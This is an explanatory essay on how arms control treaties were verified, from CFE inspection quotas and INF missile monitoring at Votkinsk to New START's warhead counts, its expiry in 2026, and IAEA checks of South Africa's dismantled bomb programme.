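The treaty came into force on 17 July 1992. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and its successor states had taken on its obligations. To set inspection quotas, the parties counted "objects of verification", meaning military units or sites that held equipment limited by the treaty. A state had to accept inspections at a fixed percentage of its declared objects in each of four periods.

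| Period | Length | Share of declared objects open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline validation | 120 days from July 1992 | 20% |
| Reduction | 3 years | 10% a year |
| Validation of residual levels | 120 days from November 1995 | 20% |
| Residual period | Unlimited, from March 1996 | 15% a year |

During the baseline period, the parties could check one another's declarations while the forces were still at or near their largest. During the reduction period, they could watch equipment being destroyed or converted as often as they liked, so the quota for ordinary inspections fell. For the next 120 days, the treaty allowed inspections of the remaining forces at about six times that pace, to find out whether each state had come down to its limits. After that, inspections under the 15% quota were meant to show that each state stayed within them.

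This is close to the second of the American options of 1983, in which the parties sign first and inspect before they cut, but verification did not strictly have to come first. The official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, explains that a state could begin reductions during the baseline period, at no more than two sites at a time. The treaty also did not make the cuts conditional on inspectors finding no errors. A state that found errors in a rival's declaration could take them to a joint committee in Vienna, but its own reductions were still due 40 months after the treaty came into force.

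The negotiators had settled on a 20% quota because there were too many declared sites to visit in 120 days, according to a treaty history published by the Federation of American Scientists. This gave NATO 251 inspections in the East, 45 of which it assigned to the United States, according to another part of the same history. NATO allotted countries and three-day slots to each member so that two teams would not arrive at the same site. If the quota was a fifth of the total, the Eastern states had declared about 1,255 objects. By the sampling formula, if ten sites had false figures, inspectors choosing at random would have an 89% chance of visiting at least one of them. If only one site did, the chance would be 20%. In practice each government chose its own sites, and most were keenest to visit Russia.

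Inspectors gave 36 hours' notice before they arrived in a country and named the site only after they landed. The host then had to get them to the site, normally within nine hours. Major General Robert Parker, who ran the American inspection agency, told the Senate that his teams would arrive knowing how many pieces of equipment they should find, and would report any mismatch. They had practice from more than 400 inspections under the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

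Undeclared sites were harder to inspect. A state could request a challenge inspection of any area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host had two hours to refuse. If it refused, it had to offer assurances that no equipment limited by the treaty was there. During the first three periods, challenge inspections could make up no more than 15% of a state's declared-site quota. NATO could have made at most 37 such inspections in the baseline period, covering about 2,400 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Luxembourg. Inspectors would therefore have needed satellite photographs or informants to guide them.

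The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* reports that by November 1995 the parties had carried out more than 2,500 inspections, including those of the baseline period, and that disputes had arisen in fewer than 50. The low rate of disputes is good evidence that the declarations were broadly correct for the places inspectors visited, but much weaker evidence that they were complete, since most inspections took place at listed sites or at plants where states were scrapping weapons.

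The parties had by then removed 50,170 weapons:

- 19,200 tanks
- 18,600 armoured vehicles
- 9,800 artillery pieces
- 2,200 combat aircraft
- 370 attack helicopters

The total includes equipment that the parties converted, decommissioned, reclassified or put on display rather than destroyed. It exceeded what the treaty required of them together, although Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia missed their own quotas.

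In the 120 days that followed, NATO made 246 of the 247 inspections it was entitled to, while the Eastern states made 183 of their 254. American teams led 38 inspections and recorded 11 ambiguities, which they sent to the committee in Vienna, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Level Validation Period*. Leaving aside repeat visits and changes in the number of sites, the quotas for the first three periods add up to 70% of declared objects in under four years.

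Changes other than the order of the steps may help explain this record. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, Germany had reunited, and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that in 1988 the Pact's ground forces in central Europe had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1, and that after the treaty NATO's would have an advantage of 1.7 to 1 over the Soviet Union alone. *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"* prints its memorandum with a speech by Woolsey, the chief American negotiator. With that advantage, NATO could tolerate mistakes in the baseline that would have alarmed it ten years earlier.

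### The equipment beyond the Urals

The treaty did not apply east of the Ural Mountains. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union moved 57,000 pieces of equipment there. The move broke no rule, but it greatly reduced what the Soviet Union would have to destroy, because the treaty counted only the equipment inside its zone when the parties signed.

General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, told the Senate hearing that Moscow claimed to have moved 57,000 items of equipment, destroyed 10,000 and converted 7,000. The United States could not account for about 18,000 of these 74,000 items. Galvin said that much of the equipment was under roofs, out of view of satellites, and that the rest was scattered over an enormous country.

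Senator Jesse Helms believed that the missing 18,000 items of equipment had still been inside the treaty zone on the day of signature, and that the Soviet Union had fraudulently left them out of its declaration. He wanted the Soviet obligation calculated from American intelligence. This would have raised the number of items Moscow had to eliminate from 19,670, the figure based on Soviet data, to 37,670.

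Helms's argument was weaker than it looks, because the treaty set ceilings on what each state could keep. If the Soviet declaration was honest, eliminating 19,670 items would bring the country down to its ceilings, and eliminating 37,670 would take it 18,000 items below them. If Helms was right and the 18,000 were hidden in the zone, the Soviet Union would be 18,000 items over its ceilings after the smaller cut. Despite the false declaration, the extra equipment would violate the treaty for as long as the treaty lasted, but inspectors would have to find it with the weak tools they had for undeclared sites.

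American estimates also changed too much to be the basis of a legal duty. According to the Congressional Budget Office, some NATO officials at first believed that the Soviet Union had understated its holdings by as many as 40,000 weapons. Three months later, American estimates differed from the Soviet declaration by less than 2,000 to 3,000. Helms's figure of 18,000 came later. These figures may not all measure the same thing, since equipment that analysts have lost track of has not necessarily gone undeclared. But if the Soviet obligation had been tied to them, it would have varied between about 22,000 items and almost 60,000 in less than a year.

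The United States accepted the Soviet data for the treaty and bargained separately over the rest. The Soviet Union agreed to eliminate almost 4,000 more items to settle the dispute over its naval and coastal forces, and about 14,500 of the items it had moved beyond the Urals. With the original 19,670, this brought the total to roughly 38,000, almost exactly what Helms had wanted, though it came from different equipment.

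This still left more than 40,000 items in the east, and Galvin had to tell the senators how dangerous they were. Much of the equipment had stood through the winter with its hatches open, and at most a third was receiving maintenance. He expected Soviet commanders to use some of it for spare parts and exchange some for older tanks, leaving about 20,000 items that would worry him. None of the equipment had crews. The Soviet Union could still use it for a breakout against NATO, but would first have to train soldiers, repair the vehicles, form units and move them west. Galvin thought this would take months and that satellites would detect it.

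Moscow also promised not to turn the equipment into a strategic reserve or store it so that it could be returned quickly. This was a political commitment outside the treaty, and the treaty's inspectors had no right to check it beyond the Urals. The United States preferred this unverified promise to having inspectors at its own bases. When some senators wanted to write the promise into the treaty, Senator Richard Lugar warned that the Soviet parliament might then demand limits on equipment in the continental United States, which American negotiators had taken care to keep out.

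A baseline records what is in a particular area on a particular day, so a state that knows both in advance can prepare for the count. Checking the Soviet declaration more thoroughly would not have helped, because the equipment really had left the area. An earlier freeze on movements might have helped, if Moscow had agreed to one. However, NATO had spent forty years preparing for an attack by tanks stationed close to the West German border, and Galvin pointed out that those tanks were no longer there.

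### How the count ended

The checked figures stayed reliable only while the parties kept updating and inspecting them. Each year every state sent the others updated data, and inspectors visited a sample of the sites. In 1999 the parties signed a revised treaty to reflect the end of the Warsaw Pact, but NATO governments would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped supplying data and admitting inspectors. NATO countries stopped sending Russia their data in 2011. Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and NATO members responded by suspending it.

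The weapons that the parties had scrapped in the 1990s were still gone. But any tanks that Russia built or moved back across the Urals after 2007 appeared in no treaty declaration, and inspectors had no right to look for them. Western governments had to estimate Russian holdings from satellites and other intelligence, much as they had estimated Soviet holdings during the MBFR talks.

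## American and Russian nuclear missiles: from satellite counts to the end of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles without sending inspectors. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, they avoided their old dispute over on-site inspection by limiting only what each could count from outside the other's borders.

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, describes how the American position changed. By 1965 some American arms control specialists were arguing that satellites and other remote sensors could verify a limit on missile launchers. By July 1968 the government was privately prepared to accept a treaty verified this way, but it kept asking for inspectors until Moscow flatly refused in 1970.

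### Counting silos from orbit

The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. These launchers were silos, which are hardened shafts in the ground, and tubes in submarines. A silo takes many months to build and cannot be moved, so a satellite that passes over regularly will photograph it. A spare missile can be hidden from satellites in any shed long enough to hold it.

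Negotiators had therefore chosen to limit launchers, which they could count, but the number of launchers was a poor measure of each side's nuclear force. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced single-warhead missiles in 550 silos with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. The launcher count didn't change, but the number of warheads in those silos rose from 550 to 1,650.

The agreement barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from deliberate concealment. It exempted existing construction, assembly and overhaul practices, an exception American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exploiting. Other American complaints rested on statements Moscow had never accepted. When a senator suggested that changes to Soviet missiles were a clear violation, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger answered that they violated an American interpretation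 of an American statement, and that he was not sure how far this bound the Soviets.

According to Perry, the United States assumed that its sensors could produce conclusive evidence of a violation and that the Soviet Union could not hide a build-up long enough or well enough to threaten the military balance. It also assumed that Soviet leaders would not seriously try to cheat so long as they believed both of these things. Perry thought the reasoning held for the weapons of the 1960s but might fail for newer ones that needed no large building site. One example was the SS-20, a medium-range missile that the Soviet army carried on a truck. Some Americans feared that Moscow could quickly convert it into an intercontinental missile.

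The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, used a counting rule for missiles with multiple warheads. Satellite images could not show what was inside a missile's nose cone, but each side could watch the other's test flights. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying several, so nobody had to open a missile to check a claim that it carried only one. The United States never ratified the treaty, but both sides said they would broadly respect its limits.

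### Eliminating a whole class of missiles

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, gave the two countries three years to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders had agreed in outline that each side could keep 100 warheads on such missiles outside Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up those as well.

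A limit of zero was much easier to verify than a small permitted force would have been. If the Soviet Union had been allowed to keep some SS-20s, an inspector who found one would have had to show that it was not one of the legal ones. With a limit of zero, any missile found after the deadline would prove a violation, even if nobody knew how many others there were.

When the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, each government gave the other an updated list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment, with the coordinates of every site and the dimensions and weight of every type. The Soviet Union listed 1,846 missiles at 130 sites, and the United States listed 846 missiles at 31 sites. Inspectors could visit every listed site in the first round, whereas the later treaty on conventional forces allowed them to check only a fifth.

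*The INF Treaty*, a talk from late 1988 by Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, describes the measurements behind this baseline. Soviet officers first told his teams that an SS-20 became too unstable to remove from its canister. They eventually took one out, separated its two stages and let the Americans weigh and measure each. Inspectors elsewhere could then use those figures to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. But Lajoie also said that he could send teams only to the places on the list. Washington had proposed much wider inspection rights early in 1987 and then retreated from them, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American sites.

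The baseline inspections and the destruction of missiles overlapped:

| Date in 1988 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 11 April | Soviet media report the destruction of six SS-12 missiles |
| 1 June | The treaty enters into force |
| 1 July | Baseline inspections begin |
| 22 July | The Soviet Union begins eliminations at Kapustin Yar, with Americans watching |
| 1 August | It destroys SS-12 missiles at Saryozek |
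| 29 August | Baseline inspections end |
| 8 September | The United States begins eliminations in Texas |

Baseline inspections therefore began three weeks before the first supervised Soviet eliminations and ended more than five weeks after them. Accounts differ on when the first SS-20s were destroyed. The official American history gives 22 July, while *Soviets Destroy 3 SS-20s With Huge Explosion*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes an event on 28 August as the start. Even the later date falls within the baseline period. By the end of August the Soviet Union was destroying equipment at seven of its eight elimination sites. It had good reason to hurry because it had to eliminate more than 900 shorter-range missiles within 18 months. The United States waited until the baseline inspections were over before starting its own eliminations.

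The overlap did little harm because both sides were eliminating all the missiles the treaty covered. If a treaty cuts a force by a percentage, a state can gain by misreporting its starting total. Under a complete ban, each missile that a state really destroys is one fewer for inspectors to find, no matter when it is destroyed. A false report of destruction would have been more serious. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) cited official Soviet media for its report that six SS-12s had been destroyed by April, when neither side had yet ratified the treaty. If Moscow had kept those six missiles, they would have been missing from the June list, and inspectors would have had no particular place to look for them.

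The Soviet list omitted some missiles. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they had SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. Moscow said it had transferred them before it signed. American inspectors had been visiting listed Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since 1988, but they had no right to enter those countries' own army bases. Even perfect inspections of all 130 Soviet sites could therefore have missed all of these missiles.

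The treaty eliminated 2,692 declared missiles but did not require either country to give up any nuclear warheads. Crews removed the warheads before blowing up or burning the missiles, and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could reconfigure them for weapons outside the treaty.

### Why inspectors stayed at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union finished destroying its declared INF missiles in May 1991, but American inspectors remained outside the factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The factory had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but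 their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. If Votkinsk had kept making SS-20s, analysts using satellite images might have mistaken them for SS-25s.

Up to 30 Americans could live at the site for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the plant's perimeter and stop any vehicle big enough to carry an INF missile, but they could not enter the plant. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm when a vehicle left, and an infrared device compared its outline with that of an SS-20. Inspectors then measured the wagon and the canister inside it. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

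If the plant shipped 40 missiles in a year and four of them were disguised SS-20s, the sampling formula gives eight random openings a 61% chance of including at least one of the four. If only one were disguised, the chance would be 20%. Inspectors who opened a canister might also struggle to see past the third stage. The Americans therefore brought in a large X-ray machine to scan every missile wagon. Lajoie wanted to rule out "a missile inside of a missile", meaning an SS-20 in a sleeve that made it look like an SS-25. He admitted that the plant was not the most likely place for the Soviets to cheat, since it was the only place in the country with 30 resident Americans.

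The right to monitor a plant depended on the resemblance between the two missiles. Both countries would lose that right if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 consecutive months without assembling such look-alikes. The Soviet Union had a similar team at Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. No American missile posed the same problem as the SS-25, and the United States accepted the Soviet team for reciprocity.

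The Soviet army could also have cheated after missiles left the factory, because it could turn an SS-20 base into an SS-25 base. The treaty let inspectors return to such bases at short notice. For up to three years, the United States could also ask six times a year that Soviet crews open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases and leave the launchers in view of satellites. At former SS-20 bases, inspectors could use neutron counters to tell a missile with three warheads from a missile with one.

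From January 1995 the inspectors at Votkinsk also worked under START I, a treaty on long-range weapons. DTRA, the American defence agency that later took over the inspection work, says the monitoring was to last as long as START I was in force and Votkinsk assembled the relevant missiles. A parallel American operation at Pavlograd in Ukraine lasted less than five months. The Americans left Votkinsk in December 2009, when START I expired. Its successor, New START, required only 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant.

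INF inspections had ended in 2001, after the 13 years the treaty allowed. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a new cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019. By then the original Soviet INF missiles had been gone for almost three decades. The dispute was over new production, which inspectors no longer had the right to investigate.

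### Following individual missiles under START

START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Because both sides would keep large forces, inspectors who found a missile at a base had to determine whether it was on the list of declared missiles.

The two governments exchanged data on their forces when they signed the treaty. The Soviet Union then dissolved, and the treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994. Both sides had started withdrawing weapons by then, so some cuts again came before the baseline inspections, which took place over 120 days in 1995. Inspectors checked the numbers and types of weapons at declared bases against the latest data. The treaty gave each side seven years from entry into force to reach the final limits.

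Mobile missiles received extra attention because they were the hardest to track by satellite. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed monitors to read a unique identifier, essentially a serial number, on each mobile missile or its canister as it left the factory, and to look for the same number later at a base. As with the warhead tags that Fetter proposed, a missile with no number, or with a number listed in the data for another location, would be evidence of a possible violation.

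START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, as SALT II had done, and used that number for every missile of the type instead of counting the warheads actually on it. A missile credited with three warheads added three to the total even if it carried one. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could examine a missile of their choice to confirm that it carried no more than its assigned number.

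New START, which entered into force on 5 February 2011, counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The change of rules could greatly alter the recorded size of a force, as in this invented American example:

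| Force | START I count | New START count | Weapons it could carry as configured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles of a type credited with three warheads, each carrying one | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 bombers, each equipped for 16 nuclear cruise missiles | 200 | 20 | 320 |
| Total | 500 | 120 | 420 |

START I's counting rules overstate the missile force and understate the bomber force, counting each American bomber of this kind as ten warheads. New START's rules count the missiles correctly but leave 300 potential bomber weapons out of the total. Even a verified total could therefore mislead anyone who took it for the size of an arsenal. The negotiators accepted New START's bomber rule partly because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its aircraft, and inspectors at an air base would have seen few or no loaded weapons to count.

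Counting warheads on missiles required a more detailed inspection. Inspectors named the base they wanted to visit, and within an hour the host had to stop moving missiles out of it. When the inspectors arrived, the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile. Its crew exposed the front section, keeping the individual warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. The host had to give its figures before learning which missile the inspectors would choose, so it could not make only that missile's figure accurate.

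Each side could make ten inspections of this general kind a year, although some would be at bomber bases. Suppose all ten went to missile bases, and that one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared. If inspectors independently picked one missile at random each time, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If one missile in 50 was overloaded, the chance would be 18%. Each side could also make eight visits a year to places holding non-deployed missiles, launchers or bombers.

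New START extended unique identifiers to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. The parties updated their full data every six months and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. The treaty had no separate baseline period. Inspections could begin 60 days after it entered into force, and the limits did not apply until February 2018. The two sides had also carried out inspections under START I for fifteen years, so they were revising a familiar list after a gap of little more than a year.

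### The warheads in storage

None of these treaties limited the total number of nuclear warheads a country owned. New START stopped counting a warhead once it was moved from a missile to a bunker, even if it could be put back. The Minuteman III, for instance, can carry up to three warheads but now carries one. A country could comply with the treaty while storing the warheads it would need to exceed the limits, and inspectors had no right to count them.

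The treaties also did not cover tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, torpedoes and bombs for short-range aircraft. Washington and Moscow had withdrawn many of them in 1991 and 1992 without agreeing on any inspections. When the US Senate approved New START in December 2010, it asked the president to seek talks on the tactical weapons that remained, but no treaty followed.

New START left most warheads uncounted. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each, so the treaty count for a side at the limit of 1,550 would have covered less than a third of its stockpile. Some of the other warheads were retired and waiting for dismantlement, but an inspector would have needed access to storage sites to establish how many. Negotiators had excluded them partly because satellites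 cannot count warheads and partly because each government wanted to protect its designs. Measuring a warhead without revealing its design is a separate technical problem.

### A treaty without inspectors

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 New START inspections when they stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, but inspections did not resume. Russia withdrew its sites from inspection in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It stopped supplying the treaty data but said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

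American officials could still watch Russian missile bases by satellite, but they became less sure about warhead numbers. In its report on 2024, the State Department could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year, and said it might have exceeded the limit by a small number at times. But the department was highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits. This difference in confidence is roughly what one would expect from the history of SALT, because satellites could reveal a large expansion in launchers, but only inspections or other intelligence might reveal a few additional warheads inside existing missiles.

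In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main New START limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not restore inspections. Trump at first said it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement. Trump called for a new and modernised treaty that included China, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of a "new era" of arms control that would also include China. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, says in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down and did not try to negotiate a successor treaty.

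*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026), published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant six months after New START expired, agrees on the main facts. The newspaper's source said that the two countries had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals in those conditions.

Putin offered a freeze, so the United States would not have had to destroy any weapons based on an unverified Russian figure. The risk from cheating was also small. If Russia had accepted the limit and secretly put 100 more warheads on its missiles during the year, it would have been about 6% over 1,550, while the United States still had thousands of warheads in reserve. But Washington could not have openly loaded more warheads that year in response to China's growing arsenal. American officials emphasised China in public, and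 the lack of inspections does not seem to have been their main reason for refusing.

The longer the United States intended to rely on the limits, the more it would have needed inspectors to return. Under an indefinite freeze, every year without inspections would have given Russia more time to load stored warheads and left American officials with older data to compare against.

### China and the question of who cuts first

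China's stockpile has grown to more than 600 warheads, but the American and Russian stockpiles are each still roughly eight times as large. The Chinese government argues that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce first, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. If all three countries halved their stockpiles, China would have about 300 warheads and the others about 2,500 each. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the disparity that China objects to, much as the American plan of 1962 would have preserved the United States' lead over the Soviet Union.

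China's demand concerns which countries should cut first, but it doesn't settle whether checking should come before cutting. To come down to 600 warheads each, the United States and Russia would have to remove about 88% of their stockpiles, which consist largely of weapons no treaty has counted. They could meet a much lower limit on deployed warheads by moving weapons into storage. China would then have to rely on their word and its own intelligence to judge how many they had left.

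The same omission of stored warheads would favour China if it joined a treaty with New START's rules. Analysts believe that China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so a limit on deployed warheads might cover only a small part of its arsenal. A three-way agreement on total warheads would need inspectors at storage sites in all three countries. Revealing these sites could be most dangerous for China, which has the smallest force. Khrushchev made a similar objection about Soviet missiles in 1961.

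The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China might accept a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, because it is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has. China would not have to make cuts and would have room to grow. Satellites could check much of China's compliance, since it has built large fields of silos, but its mobile missiles would be harder to count. The Council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

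On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. In a declaration, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention reduction talks, and China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions. Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

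In December the Arms Control Association reported that the United States had no negotiations under way with either Russia or China. It proposed that all three countries, together with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to existing ones. Each government could check much of the freeze with its own satellites, but checking that no warheads had been added would require something like the New START inspections, in which inspectors open a missile and count its warheads.

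## Cuts made before inspection: tactical nuclear weapons, South Africa and Iraq

New START did not cover tactical nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow made their deepest cuts in these weapons in the early 1990s, without any inspections. In the same years, South Africa dismantled a small nuclear arsenal before admitting that it existed, and Iraq secretly destroyed weapons it was supposed to hand over to United Nations inspectors. International teams later tried to work out what South Africa and Iraq had had, but nobody has been able to do the same for the tactical weapons.

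### Promises in place of a treaty

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, destroying some and storing the rest. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises for Soviet ships, artillery and short-range missiles. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, repeated Gorbachev's promises and added that Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for anti-aircraft missiles and tactical aircraft.

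These announcements became known as the presidential nuclear initiatives. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents them as an alternative model of arms control. No treaty bound either side, and no inspector checked the results. Small groups of officials prepared both countries' positions. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* cites a study by Susan Koch, a former American official, which found that the State Department learned of the American plan only at the last moment.

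Both governments were in a hurry because the Soviet Union was breaking up and its nuclear weapons were spread across its republics. Sokov and Potter say that one of Moscow's chief concerns was controlling the tactical weapons in the Caucasus and Central Asia, and they point to an episode involving the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a nationalist movement. Washington was worried too. Russia had brought the tactical warheads back from the other republics by May 1992, seven months after Gorbachev's speech. START I, which the two countries had signed in July 1991, took more than three years just to enter into force.

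Bush also had little to lose if Moscow cheated. Many of the American shells and short-range missiles were in West Germany, where they could reach only East Germany and its neighbours, and by 1991 those countries had left the Soviet alliance. The United States therefore had good reason to remove the weapons even if the Soviet Union did nothing.

By some estimates, the two countries withdrew as many as 17,000 warheads, most of them Soviet. Nobody outside the Russian government knows the real figure, because there was never a baseline. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000. Russian officials later said that they had cut it by three quarters, which would leave about 3,000 warheads on the lowest estimate and 5,400 on the highest. Recent American estimates are lower, at 1,000 to 2,000. Yeltsin promised to destroy fractions of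 an undisclosed total, so his promises have the same defect as the percentage cuts proposed at Vienna in the 1970s.

The promises also let both sides keep weapons in storage. According to Sokov and Potter, the United States kept a significant share of its warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles until it declared them redundant in a 2010 policy review. Either side could also change its mind. In 2023 Russia said it had stationed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had given up the last of its Soviet ones three decades earlier.

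### South Africa's uranium

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and parts of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantlement on 26 February 1990. Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. The last of it went back on 6 September 1991. By then South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members but five renounce nuclear weapons. On 16 September it accepted International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all its nuclear material.

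The treaty did not oblige South Africa to say what it had used the uranium for, and the government did not disclose the bombs until de Klerk told parliament about them on 24 March 1993. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared that earlier disclosure would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. For the first 16 months, the IAEA was therefore checking uranium from a weapons programme that South Africa had not admitted to.

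The inspectors had to establish whether the declared stock of uranium was complete. As they explain in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they began with the pilot enrichment plant that had made the bomb material. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits it into a small product rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium, which contains less than natural uranium does. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the amount that comes out, plus losses. If losses are negligible, the quantity of product is:

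P = F × (f − t) / (p − t)

F is the quantity of natural uranium fed in, and f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the depleted uranium.

In a hypothetical example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 0.711% uranium-235, makes uranium enriched to 90%, and reports that its depleted uranium contains 0.30%. It should have produced 458 kg of enriched uranium. If the depleted uranium really contains 0.25%, it should have produced 514 kg. An error of 0.05 percentage points could therefore hide more than 55 kg, about the amount in one South African bomb according to published estimates.

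The South Africans had measured depleted uranium least well. They had little commercial interest in it, and the plant never had a formal programme to control the quality of its measurements. When the inspectors calculated the material balance in 1992, they found a discrepancy.

The inspectors were fortunate that South Africa had kept so many records. An inspection agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant. The inspectors said these were not enough and obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant and a history of uranium imports. They checked random samples of the records for consistency and looked closely at periods when output had risen or fallen. For instance, the pilot plant had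 stopped producing enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981, which the South Africans attributed to technical problems.

After four more visits and a detailed review of the plant's running and shutdown periods, the inspectors greatly reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the balance was consistent with the uranium fed in, given the normal uncertainties in such data. The inspectors also separately estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, using thousands of operating records and technical reports, some of which described chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process gas and building materials. The declared amount was consistent with that estimate too.

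The second test mattered because a state could cheat on the first by leaving a batch of uranium out of both sides of the balance. But enriching that batch would have meant running the plant longer, which should have shown up in the electricity consumption and operating logs. A forger would have had to alter all of these records and keep them consistent with one another.

Some gaps remained. South Africa would not identify its foreign suppliers, so inspectors did not see the shipping documents for uranium it had imported outside international controls. It had fed some of this uranium into the pilot plant. The balance for the second enrichment plant, which made low-enriched fuel for power stations, still showed a discrepancy in 1993. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) notes that work on the discrepancy continued. The IAEA did not formally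 conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

### Reconstructing production from physical traces

In 1993 Fetter gave the name nuclear archaeology to methods for estimating a plant's past production from physical traces in its equipment and waste. The method works well for reactors that use graphite to slow neutrons down, as many plutonium-producing reactors do. Graphite contains tiny amounts of boron, and neutrons destroy the isotope boron-10 while leaving boron-11 almost untouched. If R₀ is the natural ratio of the two isotopes, the ratio after the reactor has run is:

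R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

Here σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. An inspector who measures R can solve for Φ. If R has fallen from its natural value of about 0.25 to 0.125, σΦ is 0.69. If R has fallen to about 0.063, the graphite has received twice as many neutrons. The same neutrons turned uranium in the fuel into plutonium, so inspectors can combine samples from many parts of the core with a model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it made. Boron-10 disappears too quickly to be useful in a reactor that ran for decades, so inspectors would instead measure an element whose isotope ratios change more slowly, such as titanium.

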